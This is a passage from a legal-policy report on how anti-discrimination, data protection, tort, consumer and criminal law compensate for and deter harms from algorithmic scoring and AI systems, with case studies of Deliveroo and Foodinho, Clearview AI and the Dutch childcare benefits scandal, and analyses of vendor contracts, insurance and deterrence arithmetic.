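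The unions received €50,000 plus interest and legal costs, and the riders received nothing. Zompì cited EU case law under which a symbolic sanction for discrimination is not enough, but €50,000 for a nationwide practice is close to symbolic for a multinational company. She ordered Deliveroo to publish her decision on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. She could not order it to stop using the scores, because it had dropped them eight weeks earlier.

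It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to that change. Deliveroo asked Zompì to declare the case moot but never conceded that the unions were right. A new collective agreement for riders took effect on November 3, the day after the scores disappeared. The data protection authority, Garante Privacy, was also investigating. According to its later decision, it had inspected Deliveroo's premises in June 2019, six months before the unions sued.

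That investigation ended in July 2021 with a fine of €2.5 million, fifty times the unions' award. IAPP's *Garante serves up 2.5M euro fine over gig worker privacy* reports that it covered about 8,000 riders. The Garante found that Deliveroo had collected too much data about riders, tracked their location more than it needed to, and not been open about the algorithms that assigned orders and shifts. It did not need to show that strikers did worse than other riders. The fine went to the state, but riders could expect better information because the Garante also ordered corrective measures, including more transparency, according to a summary on JD Supra.

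Foodinho, which runs the Glovo platform in Italy, ranked its riders in a similar way. In its "excellence score", high-demand hours and productivity each counted for 35%, customers' ratings for 15%, completed orders for 10% and ratings from partner businesses for 5%, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021. Its reasons included that the company had not explained the system, lacked adequate safeguards to keep the scores accurate and fair, and had no procedure for riders who wanted a human to reconsider a decision, according to Eurofound's *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023).

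A Milan court annulled Foodinho's fine as excessive. The fine was 7.29% of the company's annual turnover, which implies turnover of about €36 million, and the court took the GDPR's limit to be 4%. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, overturned that decision in 2023, as Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise* explains. The limit for a company of that size is €20 million, so the fine was well within the law. The Court of Cassation sent the case back to Milan for a new decision on the amount, which was still undecided two years after the fine.

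Zompì's order bound only Deliveroo, so unions had to bring a separate case against its rival Foodinho. In November 2023 a court in Palermo ruled that Foodinho's selection of riders was discriminatory, according to Eurofound's *All initiatives*. A year later the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million over the data of more than 35,000 riders. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*, the app tracked riders even when it was closed until August 2023, and riders whose accounts were suspended got an automatic message with no way to contest the decision. This time Foodinho accepted the Garante's ruling. Italian law halves the fine for a firm that does so promptly, which would reduce the payment to €2.5 million. The Garante also ordered Foodinho to introduce human review of algorithmic decisions and to delete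 riders' biometric data, and later extended the deadline for deletion from 30 to 120 days.

The platforms faced far larger costs under other laws. In April 2021 Deliveroo received a demand for €68.2 million in unpaid social security contributions, 27 times the data protection fine. Inspectors considered that the company organised the riders' work and so had to contribute as an employer does. Deliveroo challenged the demand but lost in 2023, when a Milan court ordered it to pay contributions (Eurofound, *Deliveroo vs INPS*).

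Criminal law went further, though it dealt with the riders' pay rather than their ranking. In February 2026 Milan prosecutors placed Foodinho under judicial control while they investigated it for labour exploitation. They allege that some riders earned up to 77% less than the poverty threshold. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo* reports that a judge, Roberto Crepaldi, confirmed the measure and told a court-appointed administrator to regularise the workers. He also required the company to recalculate riders' past pay and introduce an algorithm that guarantees them an income compatible with Italy's constitution. This measure and a similar one against Deliveroo together cover about 60,000 riders (Caruso, 2026).

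Crepaldi gave these orders before any trial, and the allegations against Foodinho remain unproven. Il Sole 24 Ore later reported that Glovo was due to raise its minimum gross rate from €10 to €14 an hour on June 1, 2026. USB, a rival union, disputes that riders earn €14. Its article *Rider, cos'altro ci serve* (2026) says that in August prosecutors asked the court to keep the company under control.

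### Clearview AI's database of faces

Clearview AI, based in New York, copies photographs from public websites and turns each face into a set of measurements. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared. The results may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics. After *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, authorities on two continents examined essentially the same conduct.

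Canada's federal privacy commissioner and several provincial ones began investigating Clearview in February 2020. Clearview agreed that July to stop serving Canadian customers, though it has said it intends to return, according to Torys' *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software to comply* (2025). British Columbia issued a binding order in December 2021. It bars Clearview from offering clients in the province a service that uses the faces of British Columbians who have not consented. Clearview must also make its best efforts to stop collecting their images, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian court upholds Clearview biometric data ban*.

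Clearview argued that British Columbia had no power over it. The province's Supreme Court rejected that argument and upheld the order in December 2024, and its Court of Appeal agreed on February 18, 2026. BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026) interprets the appeal judgment as confirming the broad reach of provincial privacy laws. Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case, and the parties were still filing arguments in June. An Alberta court also found that province's order reasonable in 2025, but it held that the privacy statute's exception for publicly available information was unconstitutionally narrow. British Columbia's order carries no fine and gives no money to anyone in the database. Clearview had already left the country, so in practice the order mainly affects the terms on which it could return.

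European regulators could impose fines, and did:

- Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022.
- France added €5.2 million in 2023, because the company had not obeyed the first decision.
- The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million.

These fines total about €100 million, and PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that Clearview has systematically ignored them. No authority appears to have announced a payment. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU, which leaves regulators little to seize, and American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments. Foodinho's €5 million fine was a twentieth of that total, but Foodinho agreed to pay because it wants to keep its business in Italy.

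The Austrian privacy group noyb has therefore tried to reach the company's managers personally by filing a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors on October 28, 2025. Executives could face jail (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). The Austrian offence carries up to a year in prison, but prosecutors would have to prove that the managers misused the data to enrich themselves unlawfully or to harm someone. The complaint is not a criminal charge, despite the headline in PPC Land, since only the prosecutors can bring one. If they do, Clearview's executives would have a reason to avoid travelling to Europe, which an unpaid company fine does not give them.

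The strongest legal limits on Clearview came from Illinois. In May 2022 the company settled a suit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had brought under the state's biometric privacy act. It accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the act, and set up an opt-out procedure for Illinois residents. The Seventh Circuit's *In re* (2026), a federal appeal court's ruling in a separate class action, notes that Clearview's customers have since included only government agencies and their contractors. Before the settlement, private companies had used the database to identify people in surveillance footage. The people in the photographs received no money from the ACLU's suit.

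The class action, which was supposed to provide compensation, combined eleven lawsuits on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in Clearview's database. Illinois residents could rely on their state's biometric act, which sets fixed damages. Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians had weaker claims under statutes not specific to biometric data. Everyone else had only an unjust enrichment claim, which the appeal court called speculative.

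Clearview could not afford fixed damages. The mediator, a retired judge, said it could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. In 2023 the two sides therefore agreed that the class would get the value of a 23% stake in the company if Clearview went public or someone bought it. At a valuation of $225 million in January 2024, the stake was worth about $51.75 million, enough to pay the act's $1,000 minimum to 51,750 people in a state of more than 12 million. If neither event happened, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or, by September 30, 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the approval of the deal.

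The agreement put no new limits on the business. All eight original class representatives refused to sign it, and the lead lawyers found four others who would. A coalition of state attorneys general also opposed it, but the trial judge approved it in March 2025. Two class members appealed.

Objectors to the Clearview settlement argued, among other things, that the victims would profit only if the business that had invaded their privacy kept growing. They quoted a law review article that accused such settlements of "transforming victims into shareholders". Judge David Hamilton, writing for the Seventh Circuit, took the objection seriously but did not think it was enough to reject the settlement. The objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, and he considered the future of face recognition a question for legislators. Winning at trial might have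 bankrupted the company and left the class with almost nothing.

The Seventh Circuit struck the settlement down on July 13, 2026, for a different reason, the way it divided the money among the class. Each Illinois member would get ten shares, each member from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. If, to take invented numbers, 100,000 people claimed from Illinois, 200,000 from the other three states and 700,000 from the rest of the country, there would be 2.7 million shares worth about $19 each before legal fees. Someone in Illinois would get about $192, a Californian $96 and a Texan $19. The court accepted that stronger claims deserve more, but every representative who approved the deal came from one of the favoured states, and nobody had negotiated on behalf of members from the rest of the country. The case went back to the trial judge, and more than six years after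 the first suits, the people in the database had received nothing from the settlement.

New statutes may have done more for some of them. The Seventh Circuit notes that Clearview extended its opt-out programme beyond Illinois, or stopped doing business in a state, when a new biometric privacy law required it to. The database remains in use.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left many families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a computer model gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores without knowing what had raised them.

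The model was only part of the cause. Officials issued the demands and applied the repayment rules extremely harshly. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, accepted the authority's view that a parent who could not account for part of the costs had to repay everything. A persistent lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament exposed the injustice.

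In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality in the risk model and in fraud investigations, and for keeping data it should have deleted. In 2018 the benefits department still had records of the second nationalities of 1.4 million people. In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for an illegal blacklist of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Although the regulator was enforcing data protection law, it called the use of nationality discriminatory, a conclusion that an equality body would have had to reach by comparing groups.

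Those fines total €6.45 million. They go to the Dutch treasury, which also funds the tax authority, so the state in effect paid itself. The publicity and the formal finding of illegality still mattered, but the money could not have the same effect as it does on a company with shareholders.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did compare groups, and found in 2022 that the tax authority had singled out parents of foreign origin for scrutiny more often than others. That was enough to presume discrimination in any individual complaint, so a parent could get a finding in her favour without access to the model. As in the institute's Meta case, though, the finding would not be binding, and she would get no money from it. The government admitted in 2022 that there had been institutional racism in the tax authority.

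Criminal law led to no prosecutions. The finance ministry itself reported the affair to prosecutors in May 2020 for possible discrimination and possible extortion by officials, which in Dutch law includes knowingly collecting money that is not owed. In January 2021, the month the government resigned over the scandal, the prosecutors decided not to open an investigation, because the tax authority is part of the state, which is immune from prosecution, and they saw no sign of criminal intent by individual officials.

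The money for parents came from a political decision instead. In December 2020 the government promised a flat €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, whatever the loss. More than 69,000 people registered, and officials had assessed them all by the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). The average award was about €40,400. According to the government's answers to the Senate, Eerste Kamer (2026), about 60% of the recognised victims received the minimum and the rest received more, which implies an average of about €56,000 for those who received more. By the end of 2025 the state had paid more than €1.7 billion under this part of the scheme, over 260 times the two fines. At the average award, that suggests around 42,000 compensated parents.

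Many families also got other help. For parents with debt problems from that period, the state cancelled 98% of public debts and paid off 97% of private arrears. A government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, puts the average at about €117,500 for a family that used every part of the scheme except compensation for additional damage. Children, former partners and surviving relatives have separate arrangements (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

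No parent had to prove that software, rather than an official, had caused her loss. The trade-off is that the payments match individual losses poorly. When senators asked in how many cases the compensation had exceeded the actual damage, the government gave the averages and the total but no count. Parents with larger losses had to apply separately for additional damages by March 31, 2026, and 286 more applied in the two months after the deadline, according to a Dutch government letter. The scheme took five years to complete its assessments, even though it required so little proof.

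The fines also came too late to change the system. The tax authority stopped using nationality to score risk in October 2018, more than three years before the first fine, and switched off the blacklist in February 2020. Deliveroo dropped its scores before the Bologna ruling, and Clearview left Canada before the provincial order. In each case, investigators or journalists were already asking questions or soon would be. This scrutiny may have had more effect than the penalties, but the dates alone are not enough to prove it.

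### The three cases by route

| Route | Italian riders | Clearview AI | Dutch parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination | €50,000 to unions and a duty to publish the order (Deliveroo, 2020); Palermo ruling against Foodinho (2023) | No significant case | Finding that creates a presumption of discrimination (2022); no power to award money |
| Data protection: regulators | Fines of €2.5 million (Deliveroo), €2.6 million (Foodinho, amount reopened) and €5 million (Foodinho, half payable); orders to change practices | Canada: binding orders, no fine. EU: about €100 million in fines, ignored | Fines of €6.45 million, from one part of the state to another |
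| Data protection: private suits | No significant case | Illinois: ban on most private customers (2022); class settlement with a 23% stake, struck down in 2026 | No significant case |
| Tort and consumer protection | No significant case | Weaker privacy, enrichment and unfair competition claims in the same class action; nothing paid | No significant case |
| Criminal | Judicial control and an order for a new pay algorithm (2026); no conviction | Complaint to Austrian prosecutors (2025) | Prosecutors declined to investigate (2021) |
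| Other law | €68.2 million demanded from Deliveroo in social security contributions | Opt-outs extended under new state privacy laws | More than €1.7 billion to parents by the end of 2025 |
| Money to victims from the five routes | None from the ranking cases | None by July 2026 | None from the fines or findings |
| Change to the system | Deliveroo dropped its scores in November 2020 | No private customers; left Canada; database still in use | Nationality out of the risk score in October 2018 |

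Three cases cannot show how often each route succeeds. These three are well documented because they became scandals or because unions and campaigners kept pursuing them, and most people harmed by a score have no such help. In a sample of ordinary cases, people would probably have tried fewer legal routes and achieved less change.

The defendants also differed in ways that may matter more than the law. Foodinho had a business to protect in Italy, Clearview had almost no money and no European office, and the Dutch state could not go bankrupt or leave. A €20 million fine would have been easy to collect from Foodinho's Spanish parent, and an equity stake would make no sense as a remedy against a tax authority. Courts and prosecutors also had different powers. An Italian judge can put a company under an administrator before trial, while Dutch prosecutors could not charge the tax authority.

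The facts also varied somewhat, because each authority focused on the conduct its own law covered. The Garante objected to secret algorithms and excessive tracking, the Bologna court to the treatment of strikers, and the Milan prosecutors to pay. The routes also affected one another. The Seventh Circuit observed that the ACLU's settlement had weakened the class's best argument for an injunction, because Clearview had already accepted one. If the class action had come first, the table might show a ban and no stake under the same statute.

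## Whether liability reaches the developer

Sometimes one organisation is both developer and deployer. Deliveroo and the Dutch tax authority ran their own scoring systems, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to the public. But many people encounter AI through an employer, landlord or shop that licensed it from another firm. Usually only the developer can retrain the model, but the injured person knows only the deployer, so the deployer is easier to sue.

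### The legal handle in each route

| Route | What makes the developer answerable | Developers in the record | Deployers or users in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort | It made a defective product or component, or was careless towards people it could foreseeably injure | Character Technologies, Tesla, OpenAI | Air Canada |
| Anti-discrimination | It took over the customer's decision as its agent, or housing law covers its scores directly | Workday, SafeRent | Robin Pocornie's university |
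| Data protection | It is a controller, or it broke the narrower duties of a processor | OpenAI, Luka, Clearview AI, SCHUFA | Swedish police |
| Consumer protection | It made false claims, sold an unfair product or supplied the means to deceive | Workado, Evolv, OpenAI | Rite Aid |
| Criminal | It knowingly or intentionally helped an offender | OpenAI and X (investigations only) | Steven Larouche |

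In tort, the difficult case is a general-purpose model inside another company's product. The EU directive lets the injured person sue the makers of both the defective component and the finished product. American courts usually excuse the supplier of a sound component if the danger came from how another firm built it in, unless the supplier took a substantial part in that work. If a bank's chatbot gives ruinous advice, the model's developer will say that the bank wrote the instructions and chose the use. That defence is much weaker if the model makes the same mistake in every product that contains it.

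Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles data only on a customer's instructions is a processor. It must follow those instructions and keep the data secure. The customer is the controller, so it needs the lawful basis and must answer applicants' requests. A processor owes compensation only if it breaches its own duties or departs from its instructions. It becomes a controller if it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its next model. In the sample of contracts analysed in Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, 92% of AI vendors claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service required, compared with 63% across the market. A vendor that uses those rights to train a model can be liable for the training, but to challenge the score itself the applicant still has to rely on the SCHUFA ruling, which treats some scores as decisions.

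Regulators brought data protection cases against both Clearview, as developer, and a user of its software. Clearview ignored its European fines. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police about €250,000 for using the software, and a police force can't simply ignore a regulator in its own country.

Criminal law is the hardest to use against a supplier, because knowing that some customers are criminals does not make a firm their accomplice. The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in a civil case in June 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Mexico alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law. The court held that failing to stop those dealers did not amount to taking part in their crimes.

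### Rytr and customers' misuse

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Rytr tested whether a supplier is liable when customers misuse its AI. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature for generating testimonials and reviews. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the agency's 2024 complaint called fake reviews the feature's "likely only use". The complaint alleged that Rytr had given others the means to mislead the public, which is unlawful under the "means and instrumentalities" theory. It also alleged that offering a tool that could write numerous reviews regardless of their accuracy was unfair. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 a divided commission banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

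In December 2025 the commission reversed itself by a vote of 2–0. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners identified three situations in which a supplier may be liable for providing the means to deceive:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

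The commissioners found that Rytr fitted none of them. It had not written any deceptive marketing itself, and a customer could use the tool to draft an honest review. The complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published one. The unfairness theory failed partly because the agency had not adequately alleged any injury. They repeated the argument from their chairman Andrew Ferguson's 2024 dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, paper and printers.

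The commissioners were probably right about the complaint as drafted, but the order is weak authority. No court considered it, and Rytr agreed to the reversal, so nobody argued the other side. The White House's AI Action Plan had also told the agency to look for orders that unduly burden AI innovation. JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability* nevertheless predicts that marketers will cite the order in their defence.

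The pencil comparison is flawed because a pencil maker never sees what its customers write, whereas Rytr had records showing that single accounts had produced thousands of reviews. If investigators had matched some of those texts to reviews published online, the agency could have argued under the same legal test that Rytr had reason to know of the misuse. A developer that can see such patterns is in a worse legal position than a toolmaker, but the agency still has to prove what the developer could see.

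### Who pays after the judgment

If both firms are liable, the injured person may be able to collect the whole sum from either of them. The GDPR allows this and lets the firm that paid reclaim the other's share. Florida has abolished the rule for most negligence cases, which is why the jury's verdict left Tesla owing only its 33% of the compensation. In American federal employment law, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer liable under Title VII has no right to make another wrongdoer contribute. An employer that pays compensation for discrimination caused by a vendor's biased tool must therefore rely mainly on its contract with the vendor to recover any of the money.

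How much a deployer can recover from the developer depends on two kinds of contract clause. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses when an outsider sues. A liability cap is the most that one party will pay the other. Neither clause limits what a rejected applicant can claim, because she is not a party to the contract.

Mack found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally, while 38% capped the customer's, compared with 44%. Only 33% of AI vendors indemnified customers against third-party intellectual property claims, and 17% promised to comply with all applicable laws. According to Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap*, most agreements cap all liability, including indemnities, at 12 months' fees.

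OpenAI's business terms are more generous in that they exempt gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities from the liability limit, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. But the indemnity for Enterprise customers in OpenAI's *Service Terms* concerns output that infringes intellectual property, so it would not help an employer sued over biased rejections. A National Law Review article advises customers to ask for an indemnity against biased or inaccurate output and warns that the vendor may refuse.

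Customers with bargaining power can negotiate higher liability caps. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability?* (2022) found a separate, usually higher cap for particular claims in more than 32% of negotiated technology contracts but only about 6% of vendors' standard forms. A small customer, such as a landlord with forty flats, will usually get the standard form. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* says vendors also offer higher caps on more expensive enterprise plans.

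### A €1 million award, followed to the end

Suppose an employer pays €50,000 a year for a screening tool, and a court awards €1 million to applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected. Who pays the award depends on whom the court holds liable and what the contract provides.

| Arrangement | Developer finally pays | Deployer finally pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deployer liable; developer gave an uncapped indemnity | €1,000,000 | €0 |
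| Deployer liable; indemnity capped at 12 months' fees | €50,000 | €950,000 |
| Developer directly liable to the applicants | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| Developer directly liable, but the deployer indemnified it without a cap | €0 | €1,000,000 |

The applicants receive €1 million in every row, provided that whoever owes it can pay, but the developer's incentive to spend on safety varies greatly. Suppose the developer has 100 such customers, each with a 2% chance of a €1 million award in any year, so that expected awards total €2 million a year. A better testing programme would cost the developer €600,000 a year and halve the risk, preventing €1 million a year in expected awards.

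With an uncapped indemnity, or direct liability that it cannot pass on, the developer saves €1 million by spending €600,000 on tests, so it runs them. Under the cap, the tests save it only €50,000, so it has no financial reason to run them. If its customers must indemnify it in full, the tests save it nothing and direct liability loses its effect, which is why rules such as Colorado's ban on passing on the cost of one's own discrimination matter.

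Defenders of caps can reply that customers would pay for safety. In this example, the tests would save each customer €9,500 a year in expected losses, so all 100 would have reason to pay €6,000 more for the safer tool if they could tell which one it was. An employer that sees only its own applicants' scores usually can't, so it has little reason to pay extra.

Suppliers also have a fair argument about scale. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) notes that they find open-ended liability hard to reconcile with the fees they charge. Without a cap, one fault that hit all 100 customers at once could leave the developer owing €100 million on annual fees of €5 million. A higher cap for serious harms would be a reasonable compromise, but even a tenfold increase, to €500,000, would not change the decision of the developer in the example. Testing would then save it €500,000, which is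 still less than testing costs.

### When the insurer will not pay

Firms normally expect insurance to cover much of a large award. Ordinary business policies have covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers dislike this because one error can produce thousands of claims. For example, a badly calibrated inspection system can pass an entire run of defective goods before anyone notices.

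In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The insurer Berkley goes further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In July it was still unclear how many insurers would use the standard wording.

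*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It cites a report that state officials had approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist AI cover exists but is limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Courts will have to decide what the exclusions mean. The standard wording defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", which plainly covers a chatbot. An insurer might argue that a tenant score of 41 is also a response, and a landlord would reply that it is only a number.

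The largest developers' insurance also falls short of their potential liabilities. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, and it disclosed uncapped indemnities in its stock market filing (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). The company warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

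Losing insurance affects rich and poor firms differently. A rich developer that must pay from its own funds has more reason to prevent harm. A small deployer that owes €950,000 may go bankrupt, leaving the applicants with little, and a firm that expects bankruptcy anyway has less reason to care how large the award is. Both kinds of firm also lose an outside check, because insurers that sell AI cover can demand precautions. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley now ask how a customer governs its AI before covering it.

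### Models with no supplier to sue

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The deployer may have paid nothing and signed no contract beyond a licence that disclaims all liability. In that case there are no fees on which to base a liability cap, and there is usually no indemnity. The developer may be a university group with no money, or a foreign company with no assets within the court's reach.

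A developer that releases a model for download also has less control over it. It can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies, and it does not see how people use them. If a user removes the safeguards and then commits a crime, the developer will argue that this broke the chain of causation. The EU's product liability directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, so it has good reason to test a free model first. An employer that downloads one for its own use has no manufacturer to share liability with.

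### Are deployers better placed to prevent harm?

The main objection to holding developers liable is that deployers control how the system is used, since they choose the task, supply the data and supervise the staff. Morgan Lewis notes that vendors make this argument in contract negotiations for cases where a customer provides flawed data or skips an agreed human review. The FTC's allegations that Rite Aid used face recognition carelessly support the argument. If the developer paid for such mistakes, its customers would have less reason to avoid them, and it might stop selling to anyone it could not supervise.

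This is a good argument for holding deployers liable for their own mistakes, but it does not excuse the developer for faults in the model. An employer cannot see how much weight a vendor's model gives to career breaks, and may have too few applicants to notice the effect. The vendor can test the tool across all its customers, and one correction protects every applicant. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that AI harms result from the conduct of many people, who can prevent them even when the causes are widely spread. On that view, a court should ask what each firm could have done to prevent the harm, rather than look for a single culprit.

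Developers can also prevent some misuse more cheaply than their customers can. A screening company could refuse to score a file that lists the same arrest three times, so that thousands of landlords would not each have to catch the error. But the company cannot stop a landlord from ignoring a clear warning that the score is unreliable, and the landlord should be liable for doing so.

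## How strongly each route deters

Before fixing a fault, a firm can be expected to compare the cost of the repair with the fault's likely cost to the firm itself. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, built the economics of law enforcement on that comparison, assuming that people break the law when they expect to gain more by it than by obeying. The chance of punishment and its size together deter them, and the same reasoning applies to damages, fines and settlements.

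### The arithmetic

The expected sanction is the chance of liability multiplied by the sum, with a discount if payment is years away:

expected sanction = p × S ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here p is the chance, S the sum, r the yearly return the firm can earn on money it has not yet paid, and t the number of years before it pays.

Suppose a fault will cause $1 million of harm and the firm has a 5% chance of having to answer for it. If a court would award exactly the harm, the firm expects to pay $50,000, so it will not spend $60,000 on a repair that would spare the public $1 million. For the firm to take the whole harm into account, the sum must equal the harm divided by the chance, $1 million ÷ 0.05, which is $20 million. If payment is three years off and the return is 10% a year, $20 million is worth only about $15 million today, and the sum has to rise to $26.6 million. (Courts often add interest to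 damages, which cancels the effect of delay, but regulators seldom add it to fines.)

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts instead consider how badly the defendant behaved and how rich it is. In the Benavides case, Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million in total, 5.7 times its own share of the compensation. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, that sum would be right if Tesla could expect to pay for about one such crash in six. A fatal crash usually leads to a lawsuit, which suggests a smaller multiple, but the plaintiffs might well have lost without the recovered crash data.

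Courts would not allow total damages of 20 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would be constitutional, and $19 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation is 19 to 1. In the EU, compensation under the GDPR may not be punitive, so only fines can make up for the breaches that nobody pursues.

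Dividing damages by the chance of liability may set them higher than necessary. Craswell (1999) pointed out in *Deterrence and Damages* that this rule is needed only if the chance of punishment stays the same however the firm behaves. Usually, worse conduct is easier to catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless design causes $1 million of harm a year with a 20% chance of liability, and a careful one causes $600,000 with a 5% chance. With ordinary damages, the careful design cuts the firm's expected payments from $200,000 to $30,000, a saving of $170,000, while the public gains $400,000. Multiplying all damages by about 2.4 would therefore give the firm the right incentive, whereas the rule would multiply them by five for the careless design and by 20 for the careful one. Craswell also noted that where the law sets a clear standard and courts apply it without error, any penalty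 large enough to make compliance cheaper is enough.

A multiplier cannot fix some other weaknesses of liability. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, noted that an injurer may be unable to pay and that nobody may sue. A firm with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, even if a court awards $20 million. At a 5% chance of liability, its expected sanction is $250,000, and a larger award would not increase it.

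The rules of proof can also reduce the chance of liability to zero. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explained that a firm has no motive to reduce a risk if it knows that the probability that it caused any particular injury will stay below 50%. In the hypothetical case of a chatbot fault that caused five of fifteen suicides, the probability for each suicide is one in three, so the firm would pay nothing in tort, however large the awards.

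### What the enforcement figures can tell

Nobody publishes the chance of liability for AI harms under any of the five laws. In Becker's model, that chance is the share of all offences that end in conviction. Official statistics divide by the number of complaints instead, which leaves out offences nobody complained about, so they nearly always overstate the chance of liability.

The best figures are for workplace discrimination in the United States. In the 2025 fiscal year, the EEOC (2026) resolved 90,743 formal complaints, or charges, and obtained $528 million for 13,351 people without going to court, about $39,500 each. If each person had filed one charge, about 15% of charges would have produced money. Similarly, the EEOC (2021) classed 17.4% of the charges it resolved in fiscal 2020 as having merit, and found no reasonable cause in 66.8%. Under the EEOC's definitions, a finding of no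 reasonable cause does not certify that the employer obeyed the law, so 17.4% is not a reliable estimate of the share of charges that involved violations.

The EEOC rarely sues. The law firm Seyfarth counts 93 suits in fiscal 2025, a ten-year low and about one for every 950 new charges. The agency wins or settles nearly all its suits, and *The EEOC’s FY 2025 Performance Report*, a note for employers from Smith Gambrell & Russell, reports a favourable result in 96.5%. But the statute caps damages, and in one harassment case the judge had to cut a jury award of more than $2 million to $300,000.

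Most people who file discrimination charges know who mistreated them, but applicants rejected by software usually do not. If only one in a hundred (an invented figure) of the people harmed by a biased tool files a charge, a 15% chance of having to pay falls to 0.15%. Full deterrence then requires a payment of about 667 times the harm instead of about seven times.

noyb, a campaign group that brings data protection complaints, calculated in *Data Protection Day* (2025) from the regulators' own statistics that 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The rate was 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland and 0.03% in the Netherlands. noyb contrasts Spain's 378 privacy fines in 2022 with the country's 3.7 million speeding tickets, but the comparison is unfair because a camera can prove speeding, and many privacy complaints are unfounded or end with the company correcting the problem. The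 Irish Council for Civil Liberties, another campaign group, found that 83% of cross-border complaints to Ireland ended in amicable resolution, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*.

A large AI developer probably faces a much higher chance of a fine than 1.3%, because one fine can resolve thousands of complaints. EDPB (2023) reports that authorities typically fine when the processing affects many people, involves health or other sensitive data, or continues after an earlier order. A chatbot trained on the public web meets the first two conditions. Fines over the same six years totalled €4.29 billion, but noyb attributes almost 40% of that to its own litigation, so much of the deterrence depended on one private group. The totals are also unreliable. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) warns that some authorities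 keep fines confidential and that companies have appealed successfully in most countries.

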